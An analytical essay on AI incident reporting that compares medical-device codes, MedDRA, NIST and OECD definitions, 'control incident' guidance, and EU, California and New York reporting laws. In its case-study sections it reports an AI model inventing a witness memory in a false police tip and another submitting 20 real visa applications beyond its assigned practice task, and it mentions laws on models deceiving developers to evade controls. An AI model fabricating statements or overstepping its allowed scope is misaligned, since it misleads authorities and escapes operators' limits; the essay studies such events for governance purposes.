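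The main classification has only three values: malfunction, injury and death. Two of the 943 reports are filed as deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one, the reporter later clarified that the death had nothing to do with the device, and in the other, nothing indicated that the device was involved. In another report, filed as an injury, heart software gave a false negative result that the manufacturer later attributed to a human analyst's mistake. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as a customer using expired test strips.

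The three values can also hide harm. Of 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021 on devices that use machine learning, 238 were officially labeled as malfunctions, 25 as injuries, one as a death and two as other events. The written descriptions mention harm in 43. In 23 of those, patients needed extra X-rays, often because a scan had failed. A reporter could reasonably file such a small harm as a malfunction. Most of the reports had little to do with algorithms. One type of mammography machine accounted for 184, mainly because of mechanical and electrical faults.

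Babic and colleagues consider a different gap more fundamental. Each report describes one event, but some AI failures are visible only across many patients. Suppose a program gives 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The program is badly miscalibrated, since about 80 should have it. Yet no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of having the disease may still not have it. The same problem arises when a program gradually gets worse because its patients have changed. A more detailed list of codes would not bring these failures into MAUDE, because no individual case would seem worth reporting.

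Babic and colleagues mainly propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. The unit counted would then be a device over a period of time instead of an event, which suits the problem better. Babic and colleagues accept that manufacturers would sometimes fail to notice the changes they need to report.

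### Mandate, maintenance and training

MedDRA depends on legal and practical support as well as a well-organised list of words. The table compares this support with that for AI medical devices and for the public incident databases described earlier.

| Condition | MedDRA | AI medical devices | Public AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | the EU and Japan require it for drug applications | companies and hospitals must report certain events with set codes | none; people volunteer reports or software collects news |
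| Maintenance | a dedicated organisation, funded partly by subscriptions, releases two versions a year | a working group of regulators revises the codes about once a year | each database or taxonomy team makes its own revisions |
| Coders | company coders with a detailed manual | company and hospital staff with a guide and online quizzes | editors, annotators or language models |

AI devices therefore already have most of the kinds of support that MedDRA has. Their main weakness is probably the coders, the staff who fill in the form. They may know the device well but not whether its AI component caused the problem, and Babic and colleagues found little oversight of what they submit. The quizzes that accompany the 2026 guide teach people to choose codes, which will not help if nobody can establish the cause.

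The legal mandate can make a manufacturer fill in all seven groups of codes, but "Insufficient Information" is an acceptable entry in several of them. IMDRF notes that a manufacturer can submit a correctly coded report while knowing only the name of the device. An "Insufficient Information" entry is better than a blank field because it shows that the reporter did not forget, but an analyst learns no more about the failure from it.

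The mandate also covers only medical devices. If an approved dosing program doubled a patient's lisinopril dose and the patient was seriously injured, the program's manufacturer would have to report the event. These rules would not require anyone to report the same injury if the wrong dose came from a general chatbot not sold as a medical device.

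## Proposed common vocabularies for AI failures

No one maintains a dictionary of AI failures on the scale of medicine's MedDRA. Since 2024, standards bodies, government agencies and legislators have drafted parts of one. An early document specifies a term for false output. Later documents mostly define events, such as incidents and near misses, and would not distinguish a fabrication from a factuality error.

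### From "confabulation" to "control incident"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, chose the word "confabulation" in NIST AI 600-1, its July 2024 voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. The word covers false content that a model presents confidently, as well as output that departs from the user's input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier.

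NIST's definition of confabulation is broader than either research definition discussed earlier. Farquhar and colleagues count only wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, and Kim and colleagues count only those that stay wrong under every rewording. A model that confidently names the wrong target for Sotorasib confabulates in NIST's sense whether it does so once or every time. In the clinic summary, the doubled dose and the invented trial would count. The true remark about the cough arguably would too, because it is not in the note.

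NIST cannot require anyone to use its term, and there is little sign that researchers have adopted its meaning. Kim and colleagues defined the word differently in 2026, and the AI Incident Database's titles for recent court cases use "hallucinated" or "fabricated". These are only a few examples.

The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident and keeps the OECD's definition of the term, which requires actual harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. A report on Mata v. Avianca could therefore record the lawyers' overreliance on ChatGPT, which the MIT codes left out. Sidhu and colleagues describe the framework as a proposed global benchmark but do not mention any authority that uses it to collect reports.

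In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and ETSI, a European standards body. McGregor still described both efforts as "processes" in June 2026, so apparently neither had produced a finished standard.

That month, three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026). The revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), lists nine terms that need common definitions: vulnerabilities, failure modes, accidents, failures, hazards, catastrophes, misuse, incidents and adverse events. It leaves the definitions to NIST, which would bring together companies, academics, civil society groups and agencies to write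 them. NIST would also set up a national database for voluntary reports.

The bill itself defines only "artificial intelligence flaw", a condition or behavior that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw does not require harm or malicious intent. None of the nine terms is "hallucination" or a competing name for it, so the bill could achieve all its aims without making benchmark scores or medical error rates easier to compare.

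The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 unanimously, but the bill appears to have gone no further by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. NIST would then have up to three years to report on the results.

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA) introduced the term "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. A control incident is an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and, in doing so, breaks its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Actions that an attacker told the agent to take do not count.

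*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

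The new vocabulary also has problems. The agencies use the administration's preferred name, "super intelligence" (SI), while the June bill uses "artificial intelligence", so a search for one phrase could miss documents that use the other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, also uses "SI incident" for both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse. Tricking a model into helping with a crime could therefore be an "SI incident" but not an "SI control incident". The terms may change again, because NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

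### What companies must report

Laws need a narrower definition than databases do, because a company that fails to report can face penalties. The definitions and the European deadlines below come from Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
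| California, SB 53 | interference with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | the same events as in California | 72 hours |

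(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

*New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original New York bill set much higher thresholds, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage, but legislators later amended it to adopt California's definition. The two states will therefore count the same events, but New York's reports may contain less information because companies have less time to investigate.

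The European dates are less settled. The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as those in critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so the original timetable may not reflect what companies must do now. Separate duties began in August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving these models.

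These laws could treat the same injury differently. Suppose a general chatbot tells a patient to take twice her usual dose of lisinopril, and the overdose seriously harms her. If the chatbot's model is in the systemic-risk group, the developer would probably have to report the case in Europe, where a serious incident includes indirect harm to health. Neither American law seems to require a report, because nobody lost control of the model and a single overdose would not count as a catastrophe.

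Near misses mostly fall outside all three laws. The exception is California's rule on models that deceive their developers, which New York has copied and which doesn't require an injury. The rule on model weights covers theft only if it leads to death or injury.

China's reporting rule depends on content instead of harm. Companies there have had to report "illegal content" to the government since 2023, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A count of Chinese reports would therefore measure something quite different from a count of European ones.

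### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, which included "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

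The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

The table applies eight definitions to these facts. The results are the author's interpretation, not rulings by a regulator or decisions by a database's editors.

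| Definition | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | incident (near harm) | something outside the model stopped the tip |
| OECD | hazard | the tip could have caused harm, but there is no known harm |
| AIAAIC | doubtful | it became public, but was hardly a disruption or crisis |
| US control incident, October 2026 | incident or near miss | the model's instructions were unclear |
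| "Flaw" in H.R. 9333 | a flaw, if the bill became law | no harm is necessary |
| EU AI Act | not reportable | none of the listed harms occurred |
| California, SB 53 | not reportable | nobody died or was injured, and the model did not deceive its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | not reportable | same definition as California, and not yet in force |

The control-incident result is the hardest to settle. Anthropic asked the model to perform tasks on web pages, which could include filling in a form. But it did not ask the model to invent a witness statement, and a ban on destructive submissions might implicitly cover false police tips. Whether the action was "significant" is also debatable, since the tip went no further than the website. If it was not, the event could still be a near miss, because the same behavior on another form might have done more damage.

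Another episode from Anthropic's tests fits the definition better, because the operator had clearly limited the model's task to filling in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. But the definition doesn't settle whether this was one incident or 20, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem.

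In the terms used for false output, the police tip is a fabrication because the model invented a memory of seeing someone. None of the eight definitions depends on that classification, so the results would probably be much the same if the model had sent the police a real witness's statement with one wrong date.

The date of the incident is also unclear. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip was sent. Even if the event had been reportable, a 15-day deadline running from detection could have allowed this delay. The Commission's template includes the start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not define them. The end date might be 18 July or October, when Anthropic announced that it had turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

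### Conflicting definitions and fear of lawsuits

The overdose example supports Sidhu and colleagues' view that conflicting legal definitions need reconciling, even if several taxonomies can coexist. A developer that works in Europe and California would need two procedures for deciding whether to report the same injury. The false police tip supports this view less well, because the outcome is the same under all three laws. Databases and voluntary guidance disagree about the tip. They create no legal duties, but their disagreement still affects the totals researchers publish.

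McGregor thinks the larger problem is that companies do not share what they know. A written account of how a product hurt someone is useful to the company's engineers, but it can also help a person who sues. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor argues that such cases make companies less willing to document harm from AI. Agreed definitions would not change this, because a company that fears a lawsuit has the same reason to stay silent whether the event is called an accident or an adverse event.

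This explanation is plausible, but McGregor argues from incentives and gives no data on why companies withhold reports. The risk of a lawsuit does not always keep companies silent, since Anthropic disclosed the false police tip without an apparent legal duty. But that is weak evidence against McGregor's argument because the tip injured nobody, and a company would have much more to lose by publishing a detailed account of a death.

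McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments already have ways to share information about software vulnerabilities, and companies are less likely to see security reports as evidence for a lawsuit. Governments could add other kinds of incidents later. McGregor also wants them to label the records as *security* incidents, so that readers are less likely to mistake the total for a count of all AI failures.

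However, security records would leave out most of the failures that people call hallucinations, because a wrong dose, an invented court case and the false police tip can all occur without an attack. A government that started with security records might learn how to run a reporting system, but for some years it would learn little about how often false output harms people.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also from June, would require some developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, also titled *AI Incident Reporting Act*, gives a deadline of seven days and penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day a separate offence. The reports would be protected from public disclosure, which addresses part of McGregor's concern but would also keep the new cases out of public databases unless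 companies published them separately.

Mandatory reporting can also make people less candid. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that few systems are designed both to learn from accidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for different rules. People are more likely to admit mistakes to an agency that will not fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

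A single form for developers would miss events that only other people notice. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. In its records of aircraft hitting wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had submitted. Similarly, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Users, hospitals and courts would therefore also need ways to report AI failures, and their reports would need enough in common to be combined.

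### One taxonomy for every database

The simplest way to make incident records comparable would be for everyone to use the same categories. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a common taxonomy for sectors such as telecommunications and energy. It classifies each incident by type, affected system, severity, cause and harm. If databases applied it consistently, an analyst could count power failures due to faulty AI decisions across them without converting between their categories.

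The categories would work badly outside critical infrastructure. The six incident types include network disruption, security breach and "AI mismanagement", whose examples are faulty decisions and misallocated resources. The false police tip, a wrong dose and an invented court case might all go under AI mismanagement. Agarwal and Nene argue that a general taxonomy could miss details that matter in critical infrastructure, which is also a reason for hospitals and courts to want their own categories.

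Databases that share a taxonomy also need a shared definition of which events count as AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene object that AIAAIC lists smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre as an AI incident, although no AI application caused the pollution. Without a shared definition, two databases could use identical categories for causes and harms, but only one might include this event.

### What a crosswalk loses

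A crosswalk lets each database keep its own categories and translates between them. This works well when every category in one system fits inside a single category in the other. Even then, it can lose detail. For example, the crosswalk from device codes to MedDRA loses detail about false negatives and false positives.

The translation is less reliable when the categories overlap in both directions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts near harms as incidents and keeps "issues" for risks without an event, while the OECD puts both under hazards. A crosswalk between them would look like this:

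| AIID category | Possible OECD categories |
|---|---|
| Incident | incident or hazard |
| Issue | hazard |

In reverse, an OECD hazard could be either an AIID incident or an AIID issue. The loss is easiest to see with two invented collections of ten events:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 4 | 6 |
| Near harm | 3 | 1 |
| Risk without an event | 3 | 3 |
| **AIID incidents** | **7** | **7** |
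| **AIID issues** | **3** | **3** |
| **OECD incidents** | **4** | **6** |
| **OECD hazards** | **6** | **4** |

The AIID totals are identical for the two collections, but the OECD totals are not. An analyst who had only the AIID totals could not calculate the others. Writing *h* for actual harms, *n* for near harms and *r* for risks makes the reason clear:

AIID incidents = h + n, and AIID issues = r

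OECD incidents = h, and OECD hazards = n + r

If a collection contains seven AIID incidents, anywhere from zero to seven of them could be OECD incidents. Counting every AIID incident as an OECD incident would overstate the OECD total by three in Collection A and by one in Collection B.

Individual records lose information too. Suppose the false police tip enters AIID as an incident and an analyst has only that label. The crosswalk translates it as "incident or hazard". Translating that back gives "incident or issue", which covers everything in AIID and so no longer distinguishes the event from any other record there.

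The AIID counts near harms as incidents, which the OECD does not do. Analysts can estimate the share of near harms by rereading a random sample of AIID records. If 30 percent of the sample are near harms, then 1,000 AIID incidents correspond to roughly 700 OECD incidents. This estimate applies only to similar collections, and it would be out of date if companies began reporting many more near harms.

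### A minimum set of shared fields

Recording the underlying facts would avoid this loss. If each entry stated whether the event was an actual harm, a near harm or only a risk, a program could calculate both the AIID and OECD totals without either organisation changing its definition of an incident. Wei and Heim's framework already has a similar field with four values: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A "situation" is a hazard that the outside world has become exposed to but that has not yet produced an event.

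Agarwal and Nene propose 26 fields for describing an incident, plus four for the submitter and their sources. By their comparison, AIID and AIAAIC share only five of the 26: identification number, title, date, developer and the organisation that used the system. The identification numbers do not help to match entries because each database assigns its own. They also found no field for severity or cause in either database, but for AIID they considered only the basic records, not the taxonomies that annotators have applied to some of them.

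Sidhu and colleagues offer a fuller template, in which reporters mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, and can correct their reports later. The form also asks for the model's name and version, what the system did, who was affected and what might have contributed to the event. An analyst could use those answers to reclassify the event years later, as the Columbia experts did with events in antidepressant trials.

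The police tip fits most of this form. The start date is known, the detection date is an estimate, and the model is Claude Haiku 4.5. But the form has no box for a near miss, and its list of harms has no option for "none". A reporter would have to tick "other" and explain that the tip did no known harm. An analyst who counted every form with a ticked harm box as a harmful incident would include the tip by mistake.

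For false output, a shared form would also need the exact output and the source it should have matched. The template includes only a description of what the system did. If a hospital reported only that its software "hallucinated a dose", an analyst could not tell whether the software's summary had contradicted the patient's note or copied a mistake from it. Attaching both documents would settle that, although the hospital would first have to remove anything that identified the patient.
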